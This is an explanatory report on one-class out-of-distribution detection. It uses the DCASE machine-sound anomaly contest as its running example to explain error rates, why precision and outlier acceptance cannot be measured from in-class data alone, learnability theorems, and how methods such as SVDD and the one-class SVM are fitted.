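# One-class out-of-distribution detection: tuning a detector without any outlier examples

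## One-class detection and its two kinds of error

One-class classification is the task of deciding whether a new input belongs to a given class, using a model fitted only to examples of that class. An ordinary classifier that separates apples from pears is trained on examples of both, but a one-class model is trained only on apples and must then identify anything that isn't an apple, including pears, stones and kinds of fruit nobody anticipated. Banks use such models to look for fraud, network operators to look for intruders, and factories to look for failing machines.

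The in-class data are the examples that the builder fits the model to. Other writers call them normal, target, inlier or in-distribution data. An outlier is any input from a different distribution than the in-class data. Outlier detection, anomaly detection, novelty detection and out-of-distribution detection are names for much the same task, though some writers distinguish between them. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a model of cats, for which a dog would be an anomaly, a rare breed of cat an outlier and a new breed a novelty. The review then drops the distinction because the methods for finding all three are essentially the same.

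The term "one-class" comes from research on recognising vehicles and other targets in images. In the doctoral thesis *One-class classification*, Tax (2001) credits it to Moya's 1993 paper on radar images, *One-class classifier networks for target recognition applications*. But the term already appears in Moya's *One-class generalization in second-order backpropagation networks for image classification*, which seems to date from 1989.

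### A machine recorded only in good health

A microphone next to a machine can pick up a worn bearing before anyone sees a fault. DCASE, a yearly research challenge in automatic sound analysis, has run a contest on this problem since 2020, and DCASE's *Noise-aware Unsupervised Anomalous Sound Detection for Machine Condition Monitoring* (2026) describes the latest round. For each type of machine, entrants get 1,000 short training clips of healthy operation and none of a fault. In 990 of the clips, the machine runs under one set of conditions; in the other ten, something has changed, such as its speed or the noise around it. Entrants must build a system that identifies faulty machines from new clips. 51 teams submitted 168 entries, according to MERL (2026), the research laboratory whose team won the contest.

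The DCASE organisers explain that faults seldom happen and differ greatly from one another, so any collection of them for training would have gaps. Tax points out that filling those gaps by breaking machines on purpose would require "the destruction of the machine in all possible ways". The DCASE organisers did damage machines to get faulty clips for their test, but this is much more reasonable with a toy car, one of the machines they used, than with a turbine in a power station. In other fields the outliers may not exist yet, since a fraudster or an intruder can invent a method next year that nobody could have put into this year's training data. Ruff and colleagues say that labelled anomalies often don't exist and that, when a few are available, they rarely cover all the ways in which an input can be abnormal.

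### From a score to an alarm

A one-class model usually gives each input an anomaly score, a number that is higher the less the input resembles the in-class data. The builder then picks a threshold, and the detector flags every input that scores above it. In *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2*, Nishida, Harada and colleagues (2026) classify a clip $x$ as an anomaly if $\mathcal{A}_\theta(x) > \phi$ and as normal otherwise, where $\mathcal{A}_\theta(x)$ is the clip's score and $\phi$ is the threshold.

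The example system that the organisers give entrants computes such a score with an autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and is trained to rebuild it. The input and output are each 640 numbers describing a fraction of a second of sound, and the middle layer holds only eight. Training on healthy clips makes the difference between input and output small for healthy sound. The anomaly score is the average squared difference over the whole clip, which assumes that the network will be bad at rebuilding sounds unlike those in its training data. The organisers fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to the scores and set the threshold at its 90th percentile. If the curve fits, and if new healthy clips score like the earlier ones, the system will flag about one healthy clip in ten.

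A threshold is best set on clips that were not used in training, because a model tends to score its training examples as more typical of the class than new in-class examples. The in-class examples that the builder holds back for this purpose are called the calibration set.

Before training, the builder has to choose the model's hyperparameters, the settings that training does not change. Here they are the number of units in the middle layer (eight), the number of layers and the length of training. In other models they include the width of a kernel (roughly, how far the influence of each training example reaches) or the number of neighbours the model compares an input with. With labelled faults, the builder could try several values and keep whichever caught the most faults for a given number of false alarms. The DCASE contest deliberately rules this out. Entrants can practise on faulty clips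 from seven types of machine, but the organisers score them on five different types, including a sewing machine and a sander. For those five, entrants get healthy training clips and then unlabelled test clips. Nishida and colleagues defend the rule as realistic, because a customer may own a single machine of a new kind and have no way to collect faulty recordings from it.

### The four outcomes

An input is either an outlier or not, and the detector either flags it or accepts it. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 audio clips, 100 of them from broken machines, and flags 60 of those 100 clips and a tenth of the others.

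| | In-class input (9,900) | Outlier (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 990 false alarms | 60 detected outliers |
| Accepted | 8,910 correctly accepted | 40 accepted outliers |

The false-alarm rate is the share of in-class inputs that the detector flags, here 10%. The detection rate is the share of outliers that it flags, here 60%, and the outlier acceptance rate is the share of outliers that it doesn't flag, here 40%. Each rate is computed from one column of the table. A builder who has only healthy clips can fill in the first column and measure the false-alarm rate, but needs outliers to fill in the second column and measure the other two rates.

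Alarm precision runs along the top row instead. It is the share of flagged inputs that really are outliers: 60 out of 1,050, or 5.7%. That is a poor figure for a detector that catches more than half of all faults, and the cause is the base rate, the share of outliers among the inputs that the detector receives, which is 1% here. With $\pi$ for the base rate, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate,

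$$\text{alarm precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The practice data in the DCASE contest contain 100 healthy and 100 faulty test clips for each type of machine, a base rate of one half. On a test set like that, the same imaginary detector would raise 10 false alarms and 60 true ones, for an alarm precision of 86%. The precision is higher than before only because a much larger share of the clips come from faulty machines.

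Lowering the threshold catches more outliers but also raises more false alarms. The more the scores of inliers and outliers overlap, the more false alarms come with catching a given share of outliers. This overlap can be large. Ruff and colleagues note that in biomedical data, healthy people often differ from each other at least as much as they differ from patients.

Tax had vibration data from a water pump on a test bed that simulated a loose foundation, an imbalance and a failing bearing, so he could count both kinds of error. With all five sensors, a detector that rejected at most 5% of the healthy measurements had to accept about 50 to 60% of the faulty ones. After he removed the two noisiest sensors, a detector could accept all the healthy measurements and still reject more than 80% of the faulty ones. He could measure this improvement only because he had faulty measurements to test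 on.

One more measure avoids the choice of a threshold altogether. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) is the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random in-class input. Nishida and colleagues compute it by going through all pairs of one faulty and one healthy clip and counting how often the faulty clip scores higher:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N^- N^+} \sum_{i=1}^{N^-} \sum_{j=1}^{N^+} \mathcal{H}\big(\mathcal{A}_\theta(x_j^+) - \mathcal{A}_\theta(x_i^-)\big)$$

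There are $N^+$ faulty clips $x_j^+$ and $N^-$ healthy clips $x_i^-$, and $\mathcal{H}$ is 1 when the difference is positive and 0 otherwise. Perfect separation gives 100%, and random scores give about 50%.

A detector can do worse than random. On one of the toy cars, the autoencoder reached 76% when the healthy clips came from the usual conditions, but only 38% when they came from the conditions with ten training clips. In the second case, the healthy car looked more suspicious than the damaged one in about six pairs out of ten. This can happen because the detector's score measures how unfamiliar a clip is, and a new speed or a different microphone can make a clip more unfamiliar than a fault does.

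AUROC also gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use. Much of a detector's score may come from thresholds at which it flags half of all healthy machines. DCASE therefore adds a partial AUROC, which uses only the highest-scoring tenth of healthy clips and so covers false-alarm rates up to 10%. The organisers argue that people stop trusting a system that keeps raising false alarms. Both versions need faulty clips, which the contest organisers have but a factory with one healthy machine does not.

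### Two meanings of "false positive"

The last few paragraphs use plain names because the standard ones are ambiguous. Authors in this field differ on which of the two classes they call "positive" and which they call "negative".

Tax labels in-class data positive, so a false positive is an outlier that the detector accepts, and a false negative is an in-class input that it rejects. This is natural when the class is what one is looking for, such as vehicles in a radar image. DCASE instead labels anomalies positive, as a doctor does with a disease, so a false positive is a false alarm.

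Both choices are sensible, but using them together causes confusion. Here is the detector from the earlier table under each convention, with 10,000 clips and 100 broken machines.

| Usual name | Outliers are positive | In-class data are positive |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | False-alarm rate: 10% | Outlier acceptance rate: 40% |
| False negative rate | Outlier acceptance rate: 40% | False-alarm rate: 10% |
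| Recall | Detection rate: 60% | Share of in-class inputs accepted: 90% |
| Precision | Alarm precision: 5.7% | Share of accepted inputs that are in-class: 99.6% |

So two engineers could correctly report precisions of 5.7% and 99.6% for the same detector on the same day. Recall is one minus the false-alarm rate when in-class data is the positive class, and healthy clips are enough to measure it. When outliers are the positive class, recall is the detection rate, and measuring it requires outliers. Precision can't be measured from in-class data alone under either definition, because it depends on how many outliers turn up and how many of them the detector misses.

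Whether a one-class model can be tuned for its false positive rate depends on what counts as a false positive. If the term means a false alarm, the builder can set the rate by moving the threshold until the detector flags, for example, 10% or 1% of the calibration set. If it means an accepted outlier, nobody can tune for the rate, at least without extra assumptions about what outliers look like. Readers therefore can't interpret a claim that this tuning is impossible unless they know which definition it uses.

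The notation also varies. Nishida and colleagues put a plus sign on faulty clips, while Ruff and colleagues put one on the distribution of normal data. The older statistical names are a bit more consistent, as both Tax and Ruff and colleagues call a false alarm an error of the first kind (type I) and a missed outlier an error of the second kind (type II). But in Tax's scheme a type I error is a false negative, which will confuse readers who learned in statistics that type I errors are false positives. Swapping the two labels and reversing the sign of the score does not change AUROC.

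From here on, this report uses the terms "false-alarm rate", "detection rate", "outlier acceptance rate" and "alarm precision", because their meanings don't depend on which class is called positive.

### What the training data may contain

In the machine contest, someone has vouched that every training clip is healthy. Ruff and colleagues observe that most datasets for anomaly detection are unlabeled, so a log of network traffic or card payments may already contain some attacks or frauds. The builder then fits the model to the bulk of the data and hopes that the outliers are few. Even the false-alarm rate becomes uncertain, because a flagged payment could be a false alarm or a fraud that nobody had noticed.

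Contamination can also make the model accept outliers. Tax tested this on 100 artificial training points, 10% of which were outliers. His model draws a closed boundary around the data, and a setting controls the share of training points it may leave outside. When he set that share to 5%, half the true share of outliers, the boundary excluded only 75% of the outliers. When he set it above 10%, the boundary excluded most of the outliers but also some genuine in-class points. The right setting depends on the amount of contamination, which is usually unknown in a real log.

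Some builders have clean in-class data and a handful of known outliers, such as three recordings from the day a bearing failed. Tax found that such examples can improve a one-class model, and that an ordinary two-class classifier does better when there are many of them. He did not expect the two-class classifier to work well with only a few, since it learns to separate the healthy data from those particular faults and may accept data that differs from the healthy data in any other way. The examples also let the builder measure a detection rate, but only for failures much like the recorded ones.

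## Why in-class data cannot reveal precision or the rate of accepted outliers

A detector can make a mistake on an in-class input or on an outlier, so its total error has two terms. With $\pi$ for the base rate, $f$ for the false-alarm rate and $d$ for the detection rate, as before,

$$\text{total error} = (1-\pi)\, f + \pi\,(1-d).$$

The first term counts false alarms and the second counts accepted outliers. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) start from the same kind of sum in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They point out that the builder doesn't know the weights either, since training data without outliers don't show how common outliers will be.

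Cross-validation is the usual way to estimate an error before deployment. The builder splits the data into, for example, ten parts, fits the model to nine of them, counts the mistakes on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing once. If the model separates apples from pears, the test part contains both fruits, so the count covers both kinds of mistake. A one-class model of apples is tested only on apples, so the only mistake it can make is to reject one. Cross-validation therefore gives a good estimate of $f$ but no information about $d$.

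A builder who tunes for the fewest false alarms will end up with a model that accepts everything. Its false-alarm rate is zero, and its total error is $\pi$, all of it from accepted outliers. Fixing the false-alarm rate at, say, 1% prevents this failure but doesn't guarantee a good detector. A program that ignores its input and flags 1% of clips at random also has a 1% false-alarm rate, but it catches only 1% of the outliers.

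### What each metric lacks

If outliers are the positive class, in-class data can supply only two of the four possible outcomes, true negatives and false positives. Menahem, Rokach and Elovici (2011), in *Combining One-Class Classifiers Using Meta Learning*, list the metrics that therefore cannot be computed, including accuracy, precision, the F-score (usually F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and AUROC.

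| Metric | Formula | Missing quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $(1-\pi)(1-f) + \pi d$ | Detection rate, base rate |
| Alarm precision | $\dfrac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$ | Detection rate, base rate |
| F1 | $\dfrac{2\pi d}{\pi d + \pi + (1-\pi) f}$ | Detection rate, base rate |
| AUROC | Probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random in-class input | Scores of outliers |

AUROC doesn't need the base rate, but with no outliers its formula divides zero by zero.

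That failure is at least obvious. Some other metrics return a number anyway. Suppose a detector flags ten inputs in a test set of 1,000 in-class inputs. Its accuracy is 99%, which is just one minus the false-alarm rate. If the software treats in-class data as the positive class, precision is 100%, as it would be for any detector that accepts at least one input, because the test set contains no outliers to accept by mistake.

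Menahem and colleagues use two estimates that seem to get around the problem. The first, which they take from earlier work by Liu and others, rewrites the error. In the notation used here, with $A$ for the share of all incoming inputs that the detector accepts,

$$\text{total error} = A - (1-\pi) + 2 f (1-\pi).$$

The formula is correct and no longer contains $d$, but $A$ still depends on the detection rate because the incoming inputs include outliers. Menahem and colleagues suggest estimating $A$ by cross-validation. On in-class data this gives $1-f$, so the estimated error becomes $\pi + f(1-2\pi)$. This is the error of a detector that cannot tell outliers from in-class inputs and accepts both equally often. For any base rate below one half, the estimate is lowest at $f = 0$, so minimizing it again selects the model that accepts everything.

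Their second estimate replaces the F-score, but they note that with only in-class data it reduces to the share of in-class inputs accepted. They defend this by pointing out that the share tracks accuracy closely when outliers are rare, but accuracy is a bad guide in that case, as the example below shows. They report that the two estimates helped them choose between classifiers on 40 datasets, so the estimates may be useful as rules of thumb, but neither measures how many outliers a detector accepts.

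### Two worlds with the same training data

Two hypothetical factories have healthy machines that sound exactly alike, but worn bearings squeal in the first factory and rumble in the second. A builder can choose between two detectors, one that scores clips by unusual high-pitched sound and one by unusual low-pitched sound, and has set both to a false-alarm rate of 1%. In the first factory, the high-pitch detector catches 90% of the faults and the low-pitch detector catches 5%. In the second, these rates are reversed.

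The builder has only healthy clips, which come from the same distribution in both factories. So any procedure, however many clips it uses, picks the high-pitch detector with the same probability $q$ in both. It makes the wrong choice with probability $1-q$ in the squealing factory and $q$ in the rumbling one. These probabilities add up to one, so in at least one of the factories the procedure is wrong at least half the time.

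Suppose 100,000 inputs arrive, of which 1,000 are outliers. Any detector with a 1% false-alarm rate will raise 990 false alarms on the other 99,000.

| | Detector with 90% detection rate | Detector with 5% detection rate | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 990 | 990 | 0 |
| Detected outliers | 900 | 50 | 0 |
| Accepted outliers | 100 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Alarm precision | 47.6% | 4.8% | No alarms |
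| F1 | 62.3% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 98.9% | 98.1% | 99.0% |

Almost half of the first detector's alarms are real, compared with about one in twenty of the second's. In-class data can't reveal this difference, because each detector flags 1% of the calibration set. Unlabelled live inputs could hint at it, since the first detector would raise 1,890 alarms on them and the second 1,040. The last row shows that accuracy would be a poor target even if the builder could compute it, because the detector that never raises an alarm scores highest.

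Real benchmarks show a pattern similar to the two factories. *GradPCA* (2025) compares detectors built on neural networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. One, the Mahalanobis detector, flags an image if its internal features are far from those of every known class, as measured by Mahalanobis distance. Another, DICE, uses the network's confidence after removing its less important connections. On a network trained only on ImageNet, with close-up pictures of textures as the outliers, the Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 92% and DICE 88%. With the same in-class data but nature photographs from the iNaturalist collection as the outliers, DICE reached 98% and the Mahalanobis detector 23%, far worse than random. These detectors even had class labels to learn from, which a one-class model doesn't, but labels for the in-class images can't be used to determine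 what the outliers will be. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues more broadly that a classifier trained only on in-class categories can't be expected to identify outliers.

### A ceiling on alarm precision

In-class data do say something about alarm precision if the builder knows the base rate from elsewhere, such as a factory's maintenance records. Alarm precision rises with the detection rate, and the detection rate can't exceed one. Setting $d = 1$ in the formula gives a ceiling:

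$$\text{alarm precision} \le \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi) f}.$$

In the example, a detector that caught all 1,000 outliers and raised 990 false alarms would have a precision of 50.3%. Catching the last 100 outliers would therefore raise the better detector's precision only slightly from 47.6%, and any larger improvement would require fewer false alarms.

| Base rate | Ceiling at 10% false alarms | Ceiling at 1% | Ceiling at 0.1% |
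|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52.6% | 91.7% | 99.1% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 50.3% | 91.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 50.0% |

The formula can also be solved for the false-alarm rate. A builder who wants 90% of alarms to be real, at a base rate of 1%, needs a false-alarm rate of at most about 0.11%, or one false alarm per 890 in-class inputs. This check is useful to run first and requires no outliers.

Alarm precision has no matching lower limit, though. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% may catch no outliers, giving it an alarm precision of zero. Raising the threshold raises the upper limit but usually lowers the detection rate, so the real precision may not improve. For the program that flags inputs at random, alarm precision equals the base rate at every setting, however high the upper limit is. A high upper limit therefore doesn't show that a detector is good, although a low one can rule it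 out.

### No score beats chance against every outlier

A better score may well work in both factories, but Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no score works against every kind of outlier. For any score, even one based on perfect knowledge of the in-class distribution, there are outlier distributions for which the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold, so the detector does no better against them than flagging at random.

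The proof assumes that different inputs can have the same score, which is true of practically any score that reduces a recording or an image to a single number. It constructs the troublesome outliers by keeping the distribution of scores the same and changing which inputs occur among those that share a score.

Their example has two dimensions. The in-class points form a round Gaussian cloud, and the score is the log density, which depends only on a point's distance from the centre. Suppose we move every point onto the diagonal line where the two coordinates are equal, keeping its distance from the centre the same. The change from a cloud to a line would be obvious in a plot, but the detector can't detect it because every point keeps its score.

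Another score would catch these outliers but miss others. One such score is the difference between the two coordinates, which is zero for every point on the diagonal. It would miss a copy of the whole cloud shifted a hundred units along the diagonal, because the shift adds the same amount to both coordinates and leaves their difference unchanged.

Choosing the model that fits held-out in-class data best is also an unreliable substitute for measuring the missing error. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Glow, an image model already trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. They treated this model as the true in-class distribution, so they knew the true density of every image. They then trained a second Glow model on 40,000 samples from the first and stopped early. The second model fitted the in-class test images worse than the true density did, at 3.67 bits per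 dimension against 3.45 (lower is better), but separated them better from photographs of celebrities, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96. The difference is small and comes from a single pair of datasets, but one case is enough to show that the model with the better fit need not be the better detector.

In theory, a model can fit in-class data almost perfectly and still fail completely at detecting outliers. Suppose there are a million equally likely in-class inputs and 10,000 possible outliers, and a model takes 1% of the probability from the in-class inputs and spreads it evenly over the outliers. Each outlier is now slightly more probable than any in-class input, so a detector that flags improbable inputs has an AUROC of zero. Yet the average log-likelihood of the in-class data has dropped only from −13.8155 to −13.8256, a difference few builders would worry about.

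Another objection to densities, raised by Le Lan and Dinh (2021) in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, is that they depend on how the data are represented. Measuring loudness in decibels instead of sound pressure stretches one end of the scale and squeezes the other, so different clips may fall in the low-density regions even though the sounds are the same. They conclude that anyone who flags low-density inputs is relying on strong assumptions and should state them.

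### When learning is impossible

Zhang and colleagues start from a fixed score, whereas Fang and colleagues ask what an algorithm can learn. They consider a collection of possible settings, each with its own in-class distribution and its own outliers. Detection is learnable if some algorithm approaches the lowest possible error in every setting as it receives more in-class data.

If the collection contains all possible worlds, detection isn't learnable, except in the trivial case where every available detector makes the same decisions. This is because in-class data and outliers can overlap. When the same sound could come from a healthy machine or a faulty one, the best decision depends on the base rate, which isn't in the training data. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, but Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for it, which applies whenever two of the available scores rank some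 pair of inputs in opposite orders.

Detection can be unlearnable even when outliers never occur where in-class inputs do. Fang and colleagues show this for families of detectors with a finite VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family is. A finite VC dimension is normally enough to guarantee learning in ordinary classification, but it isn't enough here if the family can flag any given input and has no limit on how many inputs a detector may accept.

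If the number of possible inputs is finite, one-class detection without overlap is learnable, under mild conditions, exactly when the family contains every possible detector, except perhaps the one that flags everything. The algorithm can then memorise the in-class inputs until it has seen them all. All digital data satisfy the finiteness condition, but there are about $10^{1888}$ different greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so the result is of little practical use.

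Fang and colleagues also turn the two-factory argument into an exact condition. They group together all worlds that share an in-class distribution. If there are finitely many groups and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable if and only if, for each group and any margin, however small, a single detector comes within that margin of the lowest possible rate of each kind of error in every world in the group. The two factories fail this condition if the builder can choose only between the two detectors. A third detector that caught both squeals and rumbles without extra false alarms would satisfy it.

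Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, give the learner more freedom. They allow any detector and set no limit on how many in-class examples the learner can draw before stopping. They still assume no overlap. Even so, for every learning algorithm there is a world in which its expected error is at least $\pi(1-\pi)$. At a base rate of 1%, this bound is 0.99%, so in the worst case learning barely improves on accepting everything, which has an error of 1%.

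The proof extends the two-factory example to many factories. In-class inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, except for a gap too narrow to show in the training data, and all the outliers are at one point inside the gap. A learner that accepts the whole interval misses every outlier, but since the gap could be anywhere, one that rejects every number it hasn't seen raises false alarms nearly everywhere. The example also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever the family of detectors is simple enough for ordinary learning and contains a near-optimal detector for each world.

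### Real outliers are not arbitrary

The theorems describe the worst case, in which an opponent who knows the algorithm picks the outliers. Most machines have no such opponent, so the sound of a failing bearing, for example, isn't chosen to evade the detector. Garov and Chaudhuri suspect that practical methods work as well as they do because real data are easier than the worst case, and they suggest that a theory of average cases might give more optimistic results.

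Zhang and colleagues similarly consider it reasonable to assume that some pairs of datasets don't overlap, but call the assumption untestable. For example, CIFAR-10 contains animals and vehicles, and nobody would expect the same source to ever produce a picture of a house number. If there is no overlap, a perfect density model detects every outlier, because outliers have a density of zero.

But a model fitted to a finite sample isn't perfect, and the hidden gap shows that such a model needs more than the absence of overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri work out which further assumptions are enough. They distinguish cases where the builder can calculate in advance how many training examples are needed from cases where that number depends on the unknown distribution.

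| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| Outliers keep more than a known distance $\tau$ from the in-class region | Yes; the sample size can be fixed in advance if the region also has a known maximum width |
| The density of the in-class data, or of the outliers, changes no faster than a known limit | Yes, with the same condition for fixing the sample size |
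| The in-class region is convex, with no dents or holes | Not in two or more dimensions |
| The in-class region is convex and the in-class data have a density, so they don't pile up on its edge | Yes, but in two or more dimensions no sample size fixed in advance is enough |

The first assumption allows a simple detector that draws a ball of radius $\tau$ around every training example and flags anything outside all the balls. No outlier can lie inside a ball, so the detector accepts none, and its false-alarm rate falls as training examples are added and the balls cover more of the in-class region.

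Guaranteeing a given error may take an enormous number of examples, because the proof divides the region into small cells and requires enough examples to reach every cell that matters. If the region's maximum width is ten times $\tau$, the bound on the number of cells is 800 in two dimensions and about $10^{18}$ in ten. Real data often fill only a small part of the space, so a builder may need far fewer examples. But the autoencoder in the DCASE contest takes 640 numbers as input, and the guarantee is of no practical use in that many dimensions.

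The value of $\tau$ has to come from knowledge of the outliers. An engineer may have good reason to think that every serious fault changes a turbine's sound by at least a certain amount. A bank has less reason to think this about fraud, since fraudsters try to make their payments look like everyone else's. Fang and colleagues describe the question of when outliers close to the class can be detected as open, and the smoothness assumption in the table partly answers it. If the builder sets $\tau$ too high, the balls will include outliers, and cross-validation will score the bigger balls as an improvement because they raise fewer false alarms.

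Many one-class models rely on the cruder assumption that outliers are spread evenly around the class, so a detector that accepts a smaller volume also accepts fewer outliers. Generating artificial outliers is a way to represent such a guess as data.

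## How one-class models are fitted without outliers

If outliers are spread evenly over the space of possible inputs, the outlier acceptance rate is the share of that space that the detector accepts. Fitting a one-class model therefore usually means choosing a false-alarm rate, such as 5%, and finding the smallest region that holds the other 95% of the in-class data.

The false-alarm rate alone doesn't determine which region a detector should accept. Le Lan and Dinh point out that infinitely many regions contain 95% of even the standard normal distribution. Two examples are the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 and everything above −1.645. If outliers are spread evenly between −10 and 10, a detector using the interval accepts 19.6% of them, while one using the region above −1.645 accepts 58.2%.

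### The smallest region is a density level set

The smallest region consists of the points where the in-class density exceeds some level, so statisticians call it a density level set. Ruff and colleagues express this as follows, with $\alpha$ for the chosen false-alarm rate, $P(A)$ for the share of in-class data in a region $A$, and $p(x)$ for the in-class density:

$$\underset{A}{\arg\min}\,\{\text{volume}(A) : P(A) \ge 1-\alpha\} = \{x : p(x) > t_\alpha\}.$$

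To prove this, let $A$ be the region where the density exceeds $t$, and let $B$ be any other region that holds the same share of the in-class data. Their overlap adds equally to both volumes, so we only need to compare the parts outside it, which must also hold equal shares of the data. The density is above $t$ in $A$'s part and at most $t$ in $B$'s part, so $B$'s part must have at least as much volume to hold the same share. Therefore $B$ can't be smaller than $A$.

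If outliers are uniform, no region with the same false-alarm rate has a higher detection rate than the smallest one. Ruff and colleagues describe uniformity as a default for builders who know nothing about the outliers, and note that a better-informed guess can improve detection. In the factory where worn bearings squeal, for instance, the faults all fall in one small part of the space. A region that avoids that part would catch them even if it were much larger than the smallest one.

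One way to find a level set is to estimate the density everywhere and then apply a threshold. That method estimates the level sets for all false-alarm rates when the builder needs only one, and it takes more data than estimating that one alone. This is partly why researchers developed methods that fit a single boundary directly.

### Classification against a reference distribution

*A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) turns the search for a level set into an ordinary two-class problem. It replaces volume with a reference distribution $\mu$, which the builder chooses and which need not be uniform. Let $h(x)$ be the density of the in-class data relative to $\mu$, or how many times as often $x$ occurs in the class as under $\mu$. The builder also chooses a level $\rho$, and the detector should flag $x$ when $h(x) \le \rho$.

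Now label the in-class data $+1$ and draws from $\mu$ as $-1$, and give the two groups the weights $1/(1+\rho)$ and $\rho/(1+\rho)$. A classifier's weighted error is

$$R = \frac{1}{1+\rho}\, f + \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\, \mu(\text{accepted region}),$$

where $f$ is the false-alarm rate as before. At any point $x$, the in-class data and the reference draws compete in the ratio $h(x)$ to $\rho$. The best classifier accepts $x$ when the in-class side wins, so it accepts exactly the level set $h(x) > \rho$. Steinwart and colleagues also proved that any sequence of detectors whose error approaches the minimum must approach the level set, and vice versa.

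This formula is the total error from the previous section, with the base rate $\pi$ replaced by $\rho/(1+\rho)$ and the outlier acceptance rate replaced by the share of $\mu$ that the detector accepts. Choosing $\mu$ and $\rho$ therefore means guessing what the outliers look like and how common they are. A guessed base rate of 1% gives $\rho = 1/99$, or about 0.01.

The builder can compute this error, using held-out in-class data for $f$ and random draws from $\mu$ for the second term. Steinwart and colleagues know of no method that can measure, from in-class examples without $\mu$, how far a detector's region is from the true level set, and they strongly believe that none can exist.

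### Support vector data description

The most literal version of the principle draws the smallest ball around the training data. This is support vector data description (SVDD), which Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, modelled on the support vector machine, a two-class method. With $a$ for the centre of the ball, $R$ for its radius (no longer the error above) and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the training points, it solves

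$$\min_{R,\,a,\,\xi}\; R^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x_i - a\|^2 \le R^2 + \xi_i,\;\; \xi_i \ge 0.$$

The numbers $\xi_i$ are called slack variables. For a point inside the ball, $\xi_i = 0$. For a point outside, $\xi_i$ is the amount by which its squared distance from the centre exceeds $R^2$. The constant $C$ sets how heavily the fit penalises points outside the ball. A high $C$ makes the ball large enough to include every training point, even stray ones, while a low $C$ gives a smaller ball that leaves the stray points out.

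Solvers usually work on an equivalent problem, the dual, which gives each training point a weight $\alpha_i$ (a different quantity from the false-alarm rate $\alpha$):

$$\max_{\alpha}\; \sum_i \alpha_i\,(x_i \cdot x_i) - \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j\,(x_i \cdot x_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1,\;\; 0 \le \alpha_i \le C.$$

The centre of the ball is the weighted average $a = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$. Points strictly inside the ball get a weight of zero, points outside get the maximum weight, $C$, and points on the surface can have any weight from zero to $C$. Only the points with weights above zero, called support vectors, determine the ball.

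A ball is a poor description of most classes. But the dual uses the data only through the products $x_i \cdot x_j$, and the builder can replace these with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two points are. Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, use the Gaussian kernel

$$K(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\|x-y\|^2 / s^2\right),$$

which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The kernel width $s$ sets how quickly it falls. In effect, the kernel moves the data into a space with many more dimensions and draws the ball there. Back in the original space, the boundary can bend around the data or break into several pieces. Tax also tried a polynomial kernel but found that the Gaussian one worked better on most of his datasets.

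With the Gaussian kernel, the detector accepts a new input $z$ if

$$\sum_i \alpha_i K(z, x_i) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j K(x_i,x_j) - R^2\Big).$$

The left-hand side is a sum of bumps, one centred on each support vector, and the right-hand side is a constant, so the detector accepts inputs close enough to enough support vectors. The 2001 paper prints this rule with the inequality reversed.

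Chang, Lee and Lin, in *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description*, found gaps in the original derivation. The problem isn't convex in $R$, so a solver could in principle get stuck in a local optimum, but treating $R^2$ as the unknown makes it convex. They also showed that only values of $C$ between $1/n$ and 1 are worth trying. All values above 1 give the same model, the smallest ball around every training point. Below $1/n$, the dual has no solution and the best radius in the original problem is zero, so the detector flags everything except inputs that fall exactly on the centre. Users of their software had run into this failure. With 1,000 training clips, the useful range is 0.001 to 1.

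### The one-class support vector machine and the meaning of ν

Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, separate the data from the rest of the space with a flat surface instead of a ball. Their one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) looks for the hyperplane that keeps the training data as far as possible from the origin. With $\Phi(x)$ for the position of $x$ in the kernel's space, it solves

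$$\min_{w,\,b,\,\xi}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 - b + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad w\cdot\Phi(x_i) \ge b - \xi_i,\;\; \xi_i \ge 0,$$

and accepts $z$ if $w \cdot \Phi(z) \ge b$.

The setting $\nu$ (the Greek letter nu) lies between 0 and 1 and corresponds to $C$ in SVDD, with $C = 1/(\nu n)$. It is easier to interpret than $C$ because it is an upper bound on the share of the $n$ training points that the model leaves outside its boundary. The weights add up to 1, and every point outside has the maximum weight of $1/(\nu n)$, so there can be at most $\nu n$ such points. At least $\nu n$ points must be support vectors, since fewer couldn't bring the total weight to 1. With 1,000 training clips and $\nu = 0.05$, the model leaves out at most 50 clips and has at least 50 support vectors.

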